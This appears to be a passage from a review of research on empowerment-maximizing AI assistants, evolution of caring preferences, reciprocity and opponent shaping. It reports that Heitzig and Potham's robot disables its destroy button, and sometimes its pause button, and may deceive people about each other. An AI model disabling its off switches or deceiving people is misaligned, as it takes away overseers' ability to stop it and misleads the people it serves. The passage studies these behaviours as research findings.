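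The third layer applies the same idea to time and chance. The factor γ sets how much the future counts, η makes the robot prefer steady power to fluctuating power, and ρ makes it prefer certainty. The axioms allow three ways of adding up over time and three ways of adding up over uncertain outcomes, including some that favour inequality and risk, and Heitzig and Potham choose the ones that give the robot the incentives they want. The robot takes higher-scoring actions more often but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, because any measure of power will miss something, and maximising an imperfect measure could seriously damage whatever it misses.

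### What a robot with this objective would do

Most of the evidence about behaviour comes from small worked cases. In one, the robot decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. The robot's preferred number is (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1), where β describes how well the person chooses. This can be so many that the person often chooses wrongly, although Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot will avoid overwhelming people. With ζ = 2 and β = 3, the robot offers 19 options, and the person picks the one they want only 53 percent of the time. With five options they would succeed 83 percent of the time, but the robot gives that menu a lower score. When ζ = 2, any reasonably competent person will choose wrongly from the robot's preferred menu about half the time.

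In another case, 10 percent of the person's orders are wrong. The robot can ask for confirmation before acting, but asking causes some delay. With the same error rate and the same patience, the robot asks twice in the 2025 version and once in the 2026 version, because only the later formula counts the delay in the first round of questions. This small change is enough to alter the result because the two best scores are close.

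The robot would also make binding commitments, for instance by labelling its buttons, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. But it may disable its own off switches. Heitzig and Potham consider one button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it. For most settings, the robot leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because the person would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. In their numerical example, a person has a power of 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it. If the robot expects the person to pause it on more than about one step in eleven, it disables the pause button as well. A robot that overestimates its usefulness would disable the pause button at a lower expected rate of pausing.

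Other predictions are informal. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to split resources equally unless concentrated resources are worth far more than divided ones. They also expect it to deceive people about each other when that helps everyone reach their goals. In the repeated giving game, it might tell each of A and B that the other plays tit-for-tat, though neither does. Both would then have a reason to give, and the aggregate would rise.

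The only simulation is in the 2025 paper. A person stands behind a locked door they cannot open, and the robot treats every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without any reward for the person's actual goal. Because it includes only one person, the simulation tests the measure of individual power but not fairness or aggregation across people.

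### Groups that seek empowerment

The robot in these proposals has no interests of its own. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) gives every agent an interest in empowerment, either its own or another's. The method treats each agent's actions as a signal to its own future and everyone else's actions as interference. How each agent should best use its limited strength then depends on what the others do, so the method adjusts the agents' strategies in turn until no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone.

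Their smallest case is two pendulums joined at the tips by an elastic cord. Each agent turns its own hinge, and its empowerment is its influence over its own angle. When both agents maximized their own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one usually swung upright and held the other down through the cord. When they were about equally strong, both could get upright together. Each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent has, so their coexistence depended on neither being able to dominate the other.

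The researchers then had the right-hand agent maximize the left-hand agent's empowerment instead. The left-hand agent got upright over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could not get up alone. It needed less strength the stronger its helper was.

In a larger experiment, 125 agents moved at constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. Without any other motive, they all ended up going the same way, and each lost most of its control over its own direction. When each also maximized its own empowerment, the flock spontaneously split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and the agents kept more individual control.

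Shah and colleagues also tried a flock of 100 in which 99 agents maximized the empowerment of one leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader moved against the flock while the others lined up with one another and gave up their own freedom of direction. This is bystander disempowerment in which the helpers themselves lose empowerment. An objective with a single beneficiary doesn't limit how much the other agents can lose, however many helpers there are.

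These agents do not learn about each other or change sides. Each picks its next move as though the others would do nothing, and the leader never has to return the help and never risks losing it. The researchers hold the agents' motives fixed, so the results show what those motives produce but are not evidence that a flock would keep serving a leader if its members could stop.

### Whose options count

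The aggregate P includes only humans' power, so the robot's loss of its own power never gives it a reason to stop helping. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions about population and about who counts as human remain open. These questions matter for this formula because every additional person lowers P unless that person is all-powerful. For example, one person with 2 bits of power gives P = 2, while two people with 2 bits each give P = 1.

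If the sum includes only those who are alive, a death raises the score. Keeping the dead on the list with 0 bits fixes this, since P then falls to −0.32. Births are harder to handle because a new child lowers the score unless the list already included everyone who might be born. The formula for effective empowerment penalized having children because parents can travel less, but this formula can penalize it even if the parents lose nothing.

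Yang and colleagues point out that a joint objective also assumes the assistant knows what every bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

### With what weights

Yang and colleagues weighted the user and the bystander equally and note that there is no ground truth about whom to favour. Heitzig and Potham treat people with equal power equally, but the list of goals also affects how much weight each person gets. If the robot lists every arrangement of the partner's bookshelf as a separate goal, the partner looks powerful and gets less help. Heitzig and Potham recognize this problem and suggest making each possible state of the world one goal. The designer then no longer chooses the list, but must still decide how finely to divide the world into states.

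An assistant could also keep serving its own user within a limit. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest allowing only actions that are not expected to lower aggregate power in the long run. The robot would then refuse to give the partner 16 cells if that took away the flatmate's last choice, but would otherwise work for the partner. The user would give up less than under the joint objective. The robot would also have to do less, and could leave a trapped bystander in the corner indefinitely, because that would make things no worse than before.

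### When someone uses their options to harm others

All of these measures count the ability to lock the flatmate in as an option like any other. In Heitzig and Potham's version, this follows from an axiom that only the probabilities of attaining goals matter, not what the goals are. The calculation accounts for harm through the victim's loss of power. They expect this to make the robot reluctant to hand out the means of harming others, but they do not prove it.

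The protection can fail, as in the following example. Suppose that the partner and the flatmate can each reach 4 cells, so P = 1 with ξ = 1. A key would give the partner 8 options, one of which is to lock the flatmate into a single cell. The robot averages over the partner's possible goals, so it estimates a one in eight chance that the partner will do this. On that estimate, the flatmate's power falls from 2 bits to 1.72 and the partner's rises from 2 to 3. P therefore rises to 1.22, so the robot hands over the key.

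It should keep the key if the chance of misuse is above about 25 percent. But a robot that never forms beliefs about people's actual goals will stay at one in eight even if the partner has locked the flatmate in every evening this week. (Its model of the partner's habits could include the locking, but then the robot is predicting what this person will do with their options, and no longer treating all goals alike.)

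Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course, in which the robot starts without knowing people's goals and updates its beliefs as it watches them. It could then withhold the key from a partner with a bad record. But the robot would again have to infer intentions from behaviour, which this approach was meant to avoid. A partner who locked the door by accident could be denied the key, and one who meant harm could behave well until they had it.

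The flatmate might also retaliate, but these studies don't model that. Yang and colleagues' bystander keeps walking towards its goal however often the assistant freezes it, and Heitzig and Potham leave how people affect one another's power for later work.

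## When caring preferences survive selection

The assistants studied by Yang and colleagues and by Heitzig and Potham kept whatever objective their designers gave them. In practice, people may stop running agents that give something up to benefit others. Economists have worked on a version of this problem since 1992, when Güth and Yaari introduced what became known as the indirect evolutionary approach. In a simple two-player game where the players knew each other's preferences, they found that a preference for reciprocating was evolutionarily stable.

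The approach separates an agent's preferences, which determine its choices, from its material payoffs, which determine whether those preferences spread. In the short run, preferences stay fixed and each agent does what is best according to them, usually by playing a Nash equilibrium. In the long run, types with higher material payoffs become more common. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, point out that this long-run process can describe imitation as well as biological evolution, with each newcomer imitating a member of the population and choosing successful members more often.

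Suppose an agent's score in the giving game is its own payoff plus a times the other agent's payoff. A gift costs the giver 1 and gives the other agent 3, so it changes the giver's score by 3a − 1, and the agent gives whenever a is above one third. Such agents are called carers here, and x is their share of a large population. If agents meet at random, carers and selfish agents both receive 3x on average, but only carers lose 1 by giving, so they earn 1 less than selfish agents whatever x is.

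Caring can still survive if caring agents meet each other more often than they would by chance, or if other agents treat caring agents better than they treat selfish ones.

### Meeting one's own kind

The first possibility depends on assortment. Let r be the chance that a carer's partner is a carer, minus the chance that a selfish agent's partner is a carer. If agents meet at random, r is zero. If carers meet carers 60 percent of the time and selfish agents meet carers 20 percent of the time, r is 0.4. A carer then receives 1.8 and gives up 1, leaving 0.8, while a selfish agent receives 0.6. In general, the carer's advantage is 3r − 1, so carers spread when r exceeds one third.

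This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton developed in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. Helping spreads when r times the benefit exceeds the cost. A gene that makes its bearer help a sibling has a good chance of helping a copy of itself, and for siblings r is one half. Carers need a higher r when their help is unreliable. If one gift in five gets lost, the average benefit falls from 3 to 2.4 while the cost stays at 1, so they need an r of about 0.42.

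Hamilton's rule is about behaviour, and it leaves open which motive would produce that behaviour. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, let selection choose among almost any preferences, in a population where nobody can see anyone else's. The winner is a type they call homo moralis, which maximizes

(1 − κ) × (its own payoff) + κ × (the payoff it would get if the other acted as it does)

where κ, the degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. Selection favours the κ that equals r. With random meeting, κ is zero and homo moralis is simply selfish. In the giving game, a gift lowers the first payoff by 1 and raises the second by 2, so its total effect is 3κ − 1. Homo moralis therefore gives when κ is above one third, which is again Hamilton's threshold. This type resists newcomers because it already behaves in the way that would earn a rare newcomer the most, so a newcomer can at best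 match it.

Homo moralis differs from an altruist, although the two act alike in the giving game. Suppose the heavy box needs two lifters. Lifting together is worth 2 to each, while lifting alone gives the lifter −1 and doesn't move the box. If the partner certainly won't lift, an altruist leaves the box, because nobody would gain. Homo moralis with κ = 0.5 lifts anyway, because half its actual payoff of −1 plus half the 2 it would get if both lifted is −0.5 + 1, which is more than zero.

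Alger and Weibull take the matching process as given, so their agents can't look for caring partners. Assortment can come from geography if agents mostly meet neighbours who resemble them. For artificial agents, it could come from a company running the same agent for many customers who deal with one another. But if selfish agents can join the place where carers meet, r falls and the carers lose their protection.

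In a small population, r can be negative, because an agent never meets itself. With two carers and two selfish agents, a carer meets the other carer a third of the time, while a selfish agent meets a carer two thirds of the time. The carer averages 0 and the selfish agent 2, so the gap is twice as large as in a big population. Heller and Mohlin note that finite populations can also favour spite. Caring may therefore do worse in a market with a handful of AI systems than the usual models suggest, because those models assume infinitely many agents.

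### How a visible preference changes the partner's behaviour

Caring can also raise an agent's own payoff without assortment, if partners can see it and act differently because of it. In a single round of the giving game, a selfish partner refuses to give no matter what it knows about the other agent. In many other games, the partner's best action depends on what it expects the other agent to do.

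Suppose two partners, A and B, run a café. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a partner who works x hours while the other works y earns x(10 + 0.5y − x), so each partner's work makes the other's more productive. The table compares a pair in which both are selfish with a pair in which A gives weight 0.2 to B's payoff and B is selfish.

| | A's hours | B's hours | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
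| Both selfish | 6.67 | 6.67 | 44.44 |
| A cares and B knows it | 7.03 | 6.76 | 44.63 |
| A cares and B does not know it | 7.00 | 6.67 | 44.33 |

When B knows that A cares, B expects A to work more, which makes it worthwhile for B to work more too. A ends up with slightly more than it would if it were selfish. B gains even more, but this doesn't stop A's type from spreading, because while carers are rare, almost all selfish agents are paired with each other and earn 44.44. A's concern must be moderate, though. If A weighed B's payoff equally with its own, it would earn only 42.86.

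The result reverses if the partners get in each other's way. Suppose they run competing stalls and each earns x(10 − 0.5y − x). Two selfish owners earn 16.00 each. If one owner instead puts a weight of 0.2 on the other's payoff, that owner holds back, the rival expands, and the caring owner earns 15.85. An owner with a weight of −0.2, who wants the rival to lose, earns 16.07 because the rival cuts back.

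Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, found that the outcome depends on this difference. Economists call actions strategic complements if more from one side makes the other want to do more, as in the café, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want to do less, as with the stalls. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, describe how Possajennikov (2000) and Bolle (2000), in a comment also titled *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, extended the model to spite, which can be stable when each side's action harms the other. When preferences are visible, selection therefore favours whichever preference draws the better response, and that preference may be hostile.

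DiGiovanni and colleagues also object that such models artificially restrict what agents can do by assuming that they always play a Nash equilibrium under their own preferences. In the café example, A gains because B believes A will work 7.03 hours, and A's caring helps only by making that belief true. A selfish agent that could bind itself to the same hours would earn the same 44.63.

The other main objection is that people and machines can hide what they want. In the last row of the table, A cares about B and works longer, but B does not respond, so A earns less than a selfish partner would. The main result of *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) is that selfish preferences prevail when preferences are hidden and agents are matched at random. An earlier version of the paper also covers visible preferences, and shows that concern for how others do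 can destabilize pure self-interest when agents interact in subgroups.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) show in *Evolution of Preferences* that when agents can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that it gives the highest total payoff. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must instead be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs. The only outcomes that could be stable in the giving game are therefore everyone giving when preferences are visible and everyone refusing when they are hidden.

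### Giving only to carers

When preferences are visible, universal refusal is unstable because of what Robson called in 1990 a secret handshake. A small group of newcomers give to one another but refuse everyone else. They lose nothing against the residents, who refuse everyone, and earn 2 whenever they meet one another.

An agent that puts a fixed weight a on the other's payoff can't behave this way in the giving game, because it values a gift at 3a − 1 whoever receives it. The newcomers have to care more about some partners than others. They also have to recognize those partners, and they sometimes make mistakes.

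Suppose carers give only to partners they take for carers. They recognize 90 percent of carers correctly and mistake 10 percent of selfish agents for carers. At population share x, a carer receives 3 × 0.9x and gives 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), while a selfish agent receives 3 × 0.1x and gives nothing. The carer's net advantage is 1.6x − 0.1, so carers spread once they make up more than 6.25 percent of the population. Below that share, they meet each other so rarely that their gifts to selfish agents leave them worse off than selfish agents, and they die out.

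The threshold rises quickly with the rate of false alarms. The shares below assume that carers still recognize 90 percent of their own kind.

| Selfish agents mistaken for carers | Share above which carers spread |
|---|---|
| 0% | any |
| 10% | 6.25% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 62.5% |
| 60% or more | none |

A group of carers too small to spread when agents meet at random could still begin to spread if its members met one another often enough. Assortment and recognition can therefore work together, and assortment helps most while carers are rare.

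The larger danger is that selfish agents learn to look like carers. If they imitate the signal perfectly, carers can't tell them apart and give to 90 percent of all partners. Everyone then receives 2.7x, but only the carers give, so they earn 0.9 less than the selfish agents whatever the carers' share of the population.

Robert Frank proposed in 1987 that a conscience could work as a commitment device because others can detect it, if imperfectly, from outward signs. He also recognized that selfish people would copy those signs. Robson and Samuelson argued in 2011 that a successful signal attracts imitators until it is no longer informative, which may lead to an endless cycle of new signals and imitators. Judging partners by their actions doesn't avoid the problem, because a selfish agent can give while it is being assessed.

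### What deception has to cost

In Heller and Mohlin's model, the ability to deceive evolves together with preferences. Each agent has a preference and a level of cognitive skill, and a higher level subtracts more from its payoff. When two agents differ in skill, there is some chance that the more skilled one deceives the other. The deceiver sees its victim's preferences exactly and can choose which action the victim expects from it. If the deception fails, or the two are equally skilled, each sees the other's preferences and they play a Nash equilibrium.

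They prove that in almost all games, only efficient outcomes can be stable. If agents have a way to punish, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain from deviating alone is smaller than the effective cost of deception. This effective cost is the smallest value, across skill levels, of a level's cost divided by its chance of deceiving an agent at the lowest level.

In the giving game, the gain from deviating is 1. Suppose a level of skill at deception costs 0.3 a round and works half the time. Its effective cost is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, which is less than 1, so deceivers gain 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 a round and mutual giving breaks down. If the same skill cost 0.6 a round, its effective cost would be 1.2, so deceivers would lose 0.1 a round and mutual giving could last.

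In the model, the giving game has no stable state when deception takes few resources. The theorem rules out even a stable population of selfish agents who all refuse to give, because universal refusal is inefficient.

This conclusion relies heavily on agents of equal skill always seeing each other's preferences, as Heller and Mohlin stress. That assumption lets a few newcomers find each other and start giving, even in a population of expert liars. Carers have no such opportunity when selfish agents can imitate a signal perfectly and without penalty, as in the calculation above. On the other hand, Heller and Mohlin make successful deception extremely powerful, and they conjecture that the efficient states would also be stable if deception were weaker.

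### Programs that read each other

Programs can make their type visible in a way people can't, because one program can read another's source code. Suppose each player in the giving game submits a program that reads the other's code before acting. The program could give if the other program is identical to itself and refuse otherwise. If both players submit this program, each earns 2. A player who submits anything else against it receives nothing from it, so neither player gains by switching.

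This is a program equilibrium. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, credit the idea to Tennenholtz (2004), who showed that such programs can sustain cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. In a mixed population, these programs act like carers with perfect recognition. They earn 2x more than selfish ones and can spread from any share.

These programs recognize each other perfectly only because they accept nothing but exact copies of themselves. An extra space or a renamed variable makes two equally cooperative programs refuse each other. Cooper and colleagues (2025) worked out when programs can cooperate by simulating each other instead of comparing text. If each program always simulates the other, the simulations never end. One way to prevent this is for a program to give without simulating 5 percent of the time, and otherwise to simulate the other program's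 response and copy it. Two programs of this kind always end up giving, even if they are written differently. Against a program that never gives, each loses only 0.05 a round.

Reading the code is much less useful for present AI agents than in this example. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and reading them does not show directly whether the model would give. The partner would also need to know that the file it was shown is the one that is running. Agents already have a standard way to introduce themselves, the Agent2Agent Protocol. Each agent provides an "Agent Card" that lists its provider, version, capabilities and security requirements. Ao and Wu note that the card does not certify how the agent is constrained to behave.

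### Letting the weight on others evolve

Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, simulated a population in which the weight evolves and everyone can see it. Each of 10,000 agents has a trait δ between 0 and 1 and maximizes (1 − δ) times its own payoff plus δ times its partner's. All agents start at δ = 0. They meet at random, play one round and reproduce according to their material payoffs. One offspring in a thousand gets a new random δ.

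In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. An agent prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if its δ is above (T − R)/(T − S), and with a defector if its δ is above (P − S)/(T − S). When R + P > T + S, the first threshold is lower, and agents with δ between the two cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, although nobody programmed them with that rule. In the simulations, cooperation evolved only under this condition.

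The giving game is on the boundary, since 2 + 0 = 3 − 1. Both thresholds are one quarter, so no agent can be conditional, and the selfish win. Suppose instead that gifts are worth more when both sides give, and each then gets 2.5. The thresholds become one eighth and one quarter, so an agent with δ = 0.2 is conditional. It refuses to give to a selfish partner and loses nothing. When two conditional agents meet, each wants to do what the other does. In the main version of the model, such pairs choose at random, with probabilities that leave both indifferent between giving and refusing. In this example, each would give 40 percent of the time and earn 0.88 on average, enough for conditional agents to spread among selfish agents earning 0.

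But an agent with a higher δ, which always gives, does better still among conditional agents. They answer its certain gift with a gift, and it earns 2.5 each time. Unconditional givers therefore multiply until the population is easy to exploit, selfish agents return, and then conditional agents recover at their expense. Salahshour and Couzin found these cycles in their simulations. Caring persists in the population as a whole, but no single level of it is stable. (In games where cooperating is already the best reply to a cooperator, cooperators simply take over, at least while the temptation to defect is small.)

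All of this assumes that everyone knows everyone else's δ exactly. Salahshour and Couzin call this recognition the essential ingredient and leave uncertainty about it for later work. They also report that cooperation is more robust among their agents than in the standard model, where agents with fixed strategies play their neighbours on a grid. Agents in the standard model can't recognize anything, and Salahshour and Couzin concede that a rival model with recognition might have been a fairer comparison. Their model is better evidence of what caring can do when others can see it than of how well it would survive errors or lies about δ.

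### Selection by training and copying

For designed agents, training, copying and adoption take the place of biological selection, and they don't always favour the same agents.

If an agent's reward counts only its own payoff, training removes gifts in the single round much as selection would. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, applied the indirect approach to learning by letting agents' sensitivity to payoff differences evolve. Each agent repeatedly compares its current payoff with what the other action would have earned against the same partner, then switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β·d)), where d is the gain from switching and β is the agent's sensitivity. At β = 0, it switches with probability 1/2 regardless of the payoffs.

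In the giving game, refusing always scores 1 more than giving. A learner with β = 2 therefore ends up giving about 12 percent of the time, and one with β = 5 less than 1 percent. When they play each other, the β = 5 learner averages 0.35 a round and the β = 2 learner averages −0.10. Couto and colleagues found the same pattern in their prisoner's dilemmas, where sensitivity often kept rising without limit. In snowdrift games, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, sensitivity often settled at a moderate level, because an erratic player can push a more predictable one into cooperating.

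Rewarding an agent for its partner's payoff reverses the effect of sharper learning, so that sharper learners give more often. With a weight of 0.5 on the partner's payoff, the learner with β = 2 gives 73 percent of the time, and the sharper learner, with β = 5, gives 92 percent. If a company then keeps the agents with the best material results, it will favour the caring agents that learned poorly and so give less often.

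Whether caring agents survive then depends on how the company measures results. In nature, only the individual's own payoffs matter, but whoever copies artificial agents can choose what to count. Suppose agents meet at random and a company ranks each one by its own payoff plus s times its partner's. A carer then scores 3s − 1 higher than a selfish agent, so copying favours carers when s is above one third. If the company owns both robots in a warehouse, it has good reason to count both payoffs equally (s = 1), and carers score 2 higher. If the partner belongs to a competitor, s is probably close to zero. Caring agents should therefore last longer inside an organization than in dealings between organizations.

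Agents that can copy themselves would not be subject to this choice. Ao and Wu describe a model by Ely and Szentes (2024) in which AI is part of self-reproducing machines. In that model, an AI that promotes its own copying can spread while making production less efficient, especially if others can't fully see how it works.

### An AI that can only cooperate

Selection also happens at adoption, because users choose which agents act for them. Hendrycks (2023) argued that an unconstrained AI has a competitive advantage, since it can behave responsibly when that benefits it and act otherwise when it doesn't. Ao and Wu begin by replying that a visible constraint also changes how others respond, which can make the constraint worth having.

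In their model, some people are selfish and the rest are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction when both sides cooperate. Nobody can tell which type another person is. Before an encounter, each side chooses either a "moral AI" that can only cooperate or an unconstrained one, and sees the other's choice. The AI has no preferences. The mix of human preferences evolves according to people's material payoffs.

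The giving game illustrates the model. Suppose mutual giving is worth an extra 2 to a conditional cooperator. Without AI, conditional cooperators give only if they expect at least half of the others to give. If they make up 40 percent of the population, everyone refuses. Both types earn 0, and the conditional cooperators' share stays at 40 percent.

When the moral AI is available, 62.5 percent of conditional cooperators adopt it, and no selfish people do. Other conditional cooperators see the commitment and respond with gifts, so cooperation appears where there was none. Selfish people also see the commitment, and their average material payoff is now the highest at 0.75, compared with 0.50 for conditional cooperators who keep the unconstrained AI and 0.20 for adopters. Adopters accept a lower payoff because they value mutual giving for its own sake.

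The selfish type therefore spreads. As conditional cooperators become rarer, fewer of them find the commitment worthwhile. Adoption approaches zero as their share falls towards 20 percent, and selection then stops. The population returns to universal refusal, with half as many conditional cooperators as it would have kept if nobody had offered the moral AI. Ao and Wu call the technology self-liquidating because it uses up the preferences that created demand for it.

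Two imperfections move the end point in opposite directions. If people see the other side's AI only 90 percent of the time, the commitment is worth less, so people abandon it sooner and the share stops at about 22 percent. If the moral AI is always visible but its user can get around it 10 percent of the time, adopters sometimes escape being exploited. They therefore keep using it for longer, and the share falls to just under 19 percent, which is worse for cooperative preferences than if the constraint were completely binding.

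The model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that material success in such encounters determines which human preferences spread. The result also depends on the moral AI having a very simple morality, since it gives even to a partner who has visibly kept the option to refuse. A program that gave only to other committed programs would not have this weakness.

Ao and Wu come closest to that when they let people decline an encounter after seeing the other side's AI. Suppose each side gets less from declining than from mutual giving, but more than from giving and getting nothing back. In one equilibrium, everyone then adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. Selfish people adopt it too, because they would otherwise have no partners. They and the conditional cooperators both earn 2, so being able to decline can stop selection against the conditional cooperators. But there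 are other equilibria in which selfish people still earn more, and none in which conditional cooperators do.

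## Reciprocity, gifts and influence on what others learn

In a single encounter, carers need some way to recognize each other before they act. If the same two agents meet again, a helper can instead respond to what its partner did last time.

### How likely another round must be

Suppose A and B play the giving game, and after each round there is a chance w of another. Both give until someone refuses, and after that neither ever gives again. Game theorists call this policy grim trigger. The game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, so A earns 2/(1 − w) in total if it keeps giving. If it refuses now, it earns 3 and nothing afterwards. Giving is at least as good as refusing if

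(b − c) / (1 − w) ≥ b, which simplifies to w ≥ c/b.

The chance of another round, w, must therefore be at least one third, which means games last at least 1.5 rounds on average. With w = 0.9, games last ten rounds on average, well above this minimum.

The protection comes from the threat to stop giving, and too much concern for the partner removes that threat. Suppose each agent adds a fraction a of the other's payoff to its own. If a is 0.5, A prefers to keep giving even after B refuses, so B can refuse without consequences and A depends on B's goodwill. If a is 0.2, a gift to a refuser lowers A's reward by 0.4, so A will stop. A also gains less by exploiting B, because it counts part of B's loss. The condition becomes 2.4/(1 − w) ≥ 2.8, so a one in seven chance of another round is enough. Moderate concern therefore makes mutual giving easier to sustain.

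### Why mistakes call for forgiveness

Grim trigger does badly when help is unreliable. If one gift in five gets lost and the recipient can't tell a lost gift from a refusal, two grim-trigger players stop giving after fewer than three rounds on average. Tit-for-tat lasts a little longer, but every lost gift causes a refusal, which causes another, and nothing restarts the giving.

Generous tit-for-tat repairs some of this damage. It always gives after receiving a gift, and it gives with probability q after a missing one. But if q is too high, the partner no longer needs to give. With w = 0.9, a gift costs the partner 1 and brings back an average of

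0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 3 × (1 − q) = 1.73 × (1 − q),

because there must be a next round and both the gift and the reply must arrive. The return exceeds the cost only if q is below about 0.42. The table uses q = 0.4 and gives average totals for the whole game.

| | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat | Always giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings with its own kind | 5.0 | 11.3 | 14.0 |
| Earnings with a partner that never gives | −1.0 | −4.6 | −10.0 |
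| What that partner gains | 2.4 | 11.0 | 24.0 |

Forgiveness more than doubles what two reciprocators earn together. It also lets a partner that never gives earn 11.0, only slightly less than the 11.3 it would earn as a generous player.

Errors make forgiveness more necessary, but they also reduce how much an agent can forgive while still giving a selfish partner a reason to give. If no gifts got lost, q could be as high as 0.63. If fewer than about 61 percent arrived, even strict tit-for-tat would not be enough. A helper therefore needs a good estimate of how reliable its partner is before deciding how forgiving to be.

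*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) reviews early simulations of whether generous players take over a population. When Nowak and Sigmund let successful strategies spread by imitation, populations usually ended up refusing to cooperate. Occasionally, tit-for-tat opened the way for generous tit-for-tat, which then resisted invasion by players who refused. Imhof and Nowak added mutation and found that populations cycled indefinitely between cooperative and uncooperative phases.

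### Forcing an unequal split

An agent can also use reciprocity to take more than an equal share. Suppose A gives after 60 percent of B's gifts and never after a refusal. If B gives in a share g of all rounds, A gives in a share 0.6g over a long game. A then averages 3g − 0.6g = 2.4g per round, and B averages 1.8g − g = 0.8g. A's average is therefore three times B's, however often B gives.

This is a zero-determinant strategy. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player who remembers only the last round can force a linear relation between the two long-run average scores:

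α · s_A + β · s_B + γ = 0

For an extorter, the relation is s_A − P = χ · (s_B − P), where P is the payoff when both refuse and χ is greater than 1. In the example, P is 0 and χ is 3. Tit-for-tat has χ = 1, so both sides earn the same.

Extortion works on a partner that adapts. B gains a net 0.8 from each gift it makes, so if it keeps adapting to earn more, it ends up giving every time. A then earns 2.4 per round, more than the 2 it would get from mutual giving, and B earns 0.8. B could do better only by refusing until A changed its policy. A learner that adapts in small steps won't try this, because every refusal lowers its payoff.

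The generous counterpart gives after every gift and after 40 percent of refusals. This enforces 2 − s_A = 3 · (2 − s_B), so when B gives less than it could, A's payoff falls three times as far below 2 as B's does. B gains exactly 0.8 from each gift, as it does against the extorter. An adapting partner therefore has the same incentive to give to either player, although it earns 0.8 with the extorter and 2 with the generous player.

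When these two policies meet, the extorter averages 1.5 and the generous player 0.5. But two extorters earn 0 each, and two generous players earn 2 each. In a large population, the generous policy therefore earns more whichever type is common. A lone extorter averages 1.5 in a group of any size because it meets only generous players, but their average rises as the group grows. The extorter earns more than they do in groups of two or three, the same in a group of four, and less in larger groups. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin showed more generally, in *From Extortion to Generosity, Evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), that generous zero-determinant strategies can resist replacement and can displace uncooperative ones in all but the smallest populations.

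### Anticipating how a partner learns

Press and Dyson's extorter follows a fixed policy that someone has to choose. An agent could also learn such a policy if it took into account that its partner is learning. Choosing behaviour for its effect on what another agent learns is called opponent shaping.

A naive learner treats its partner as fixed. If θ_A stands for the numbers that determine A's policy and V_A for A's expected payoff, a naive A takes small steps in the direction that raises V_A:

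change in θ_A = δ · ∂V_A/∂θ_A

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced LOLA, which assumes that B is about to take a naive step of its own, of size η. This adds a term:

change in θ_A = δ · [ ∂V_A/∂θ_A + η · (∂V_A/∂θ_B) · (∂²V_B/∂θ_A∂θ_B) ]

The new term multiplies how much A would gain if B changed by how much A's policy affects the direction in which B learns.

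In a simplified giving game, B chooses the share g of rounds in which it gives, and A chooses the share r of B's gifts that it returns. Returning more gifts costs A, so the naive part is −g. A gains 3 − r from each extra gift by B, and raising r increases B's payoff per gift by three times as much. The bracket is therefore −g + 3η(3 − r). With η = 0.1, r = 0.5 and g = 0.5, the naive part is −0.5 but the bracket is +0.25, so a LOLA learner returns more gifts, which encourages B to give, while a naive learner would return fewer. Once B gives in every round, the bracket falls to −0.25 if r is still 0.5, and A starts returning fewer gifts.

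Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its payoffs are those of a giving game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 2 subtracted from each payoff. The table shows average payoffs per round, with the 2 added back.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LOLA and naive | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Second-order LOLA and LOLA | 0.83 | 0.86 |

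Agents played tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time in LOLA pairs, compared with 21 percent in naive pairs. An agent does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whether its partner uses LOLA or naive learning. Second-order LOLA, which assumes that its partner uses LOLA, does worse against a LOLA agent than ordinary LOLA does. Foerster and colleagues took this as encouraging evidence of stability, but warned that an adversary whose search isn't limited to small steps might still exploit LOLA.

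These results used exact derivatives and the partner's exact policy. In the Coin Game, an agent loses 2 points when its partner takes a coin of the agent's colour. When LOLA agents could read each other's policies, about 80 percent of the coins they took were their own colour. This fell to about 60 percent when they had to infer the policies from behaviour. Agents that ignored colour would get 50 percent.

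### Where LOLA's prediction breaks down

A LOLA agent assumes its partner learns naively, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Letcher and colleagues showed in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) that this mistaken assumption can stop LOLA agents from settling at an equilibrium. Their method combines LOLA with a more cautious rule that is certain to settle if it starts close enough to a stable equilibrium.

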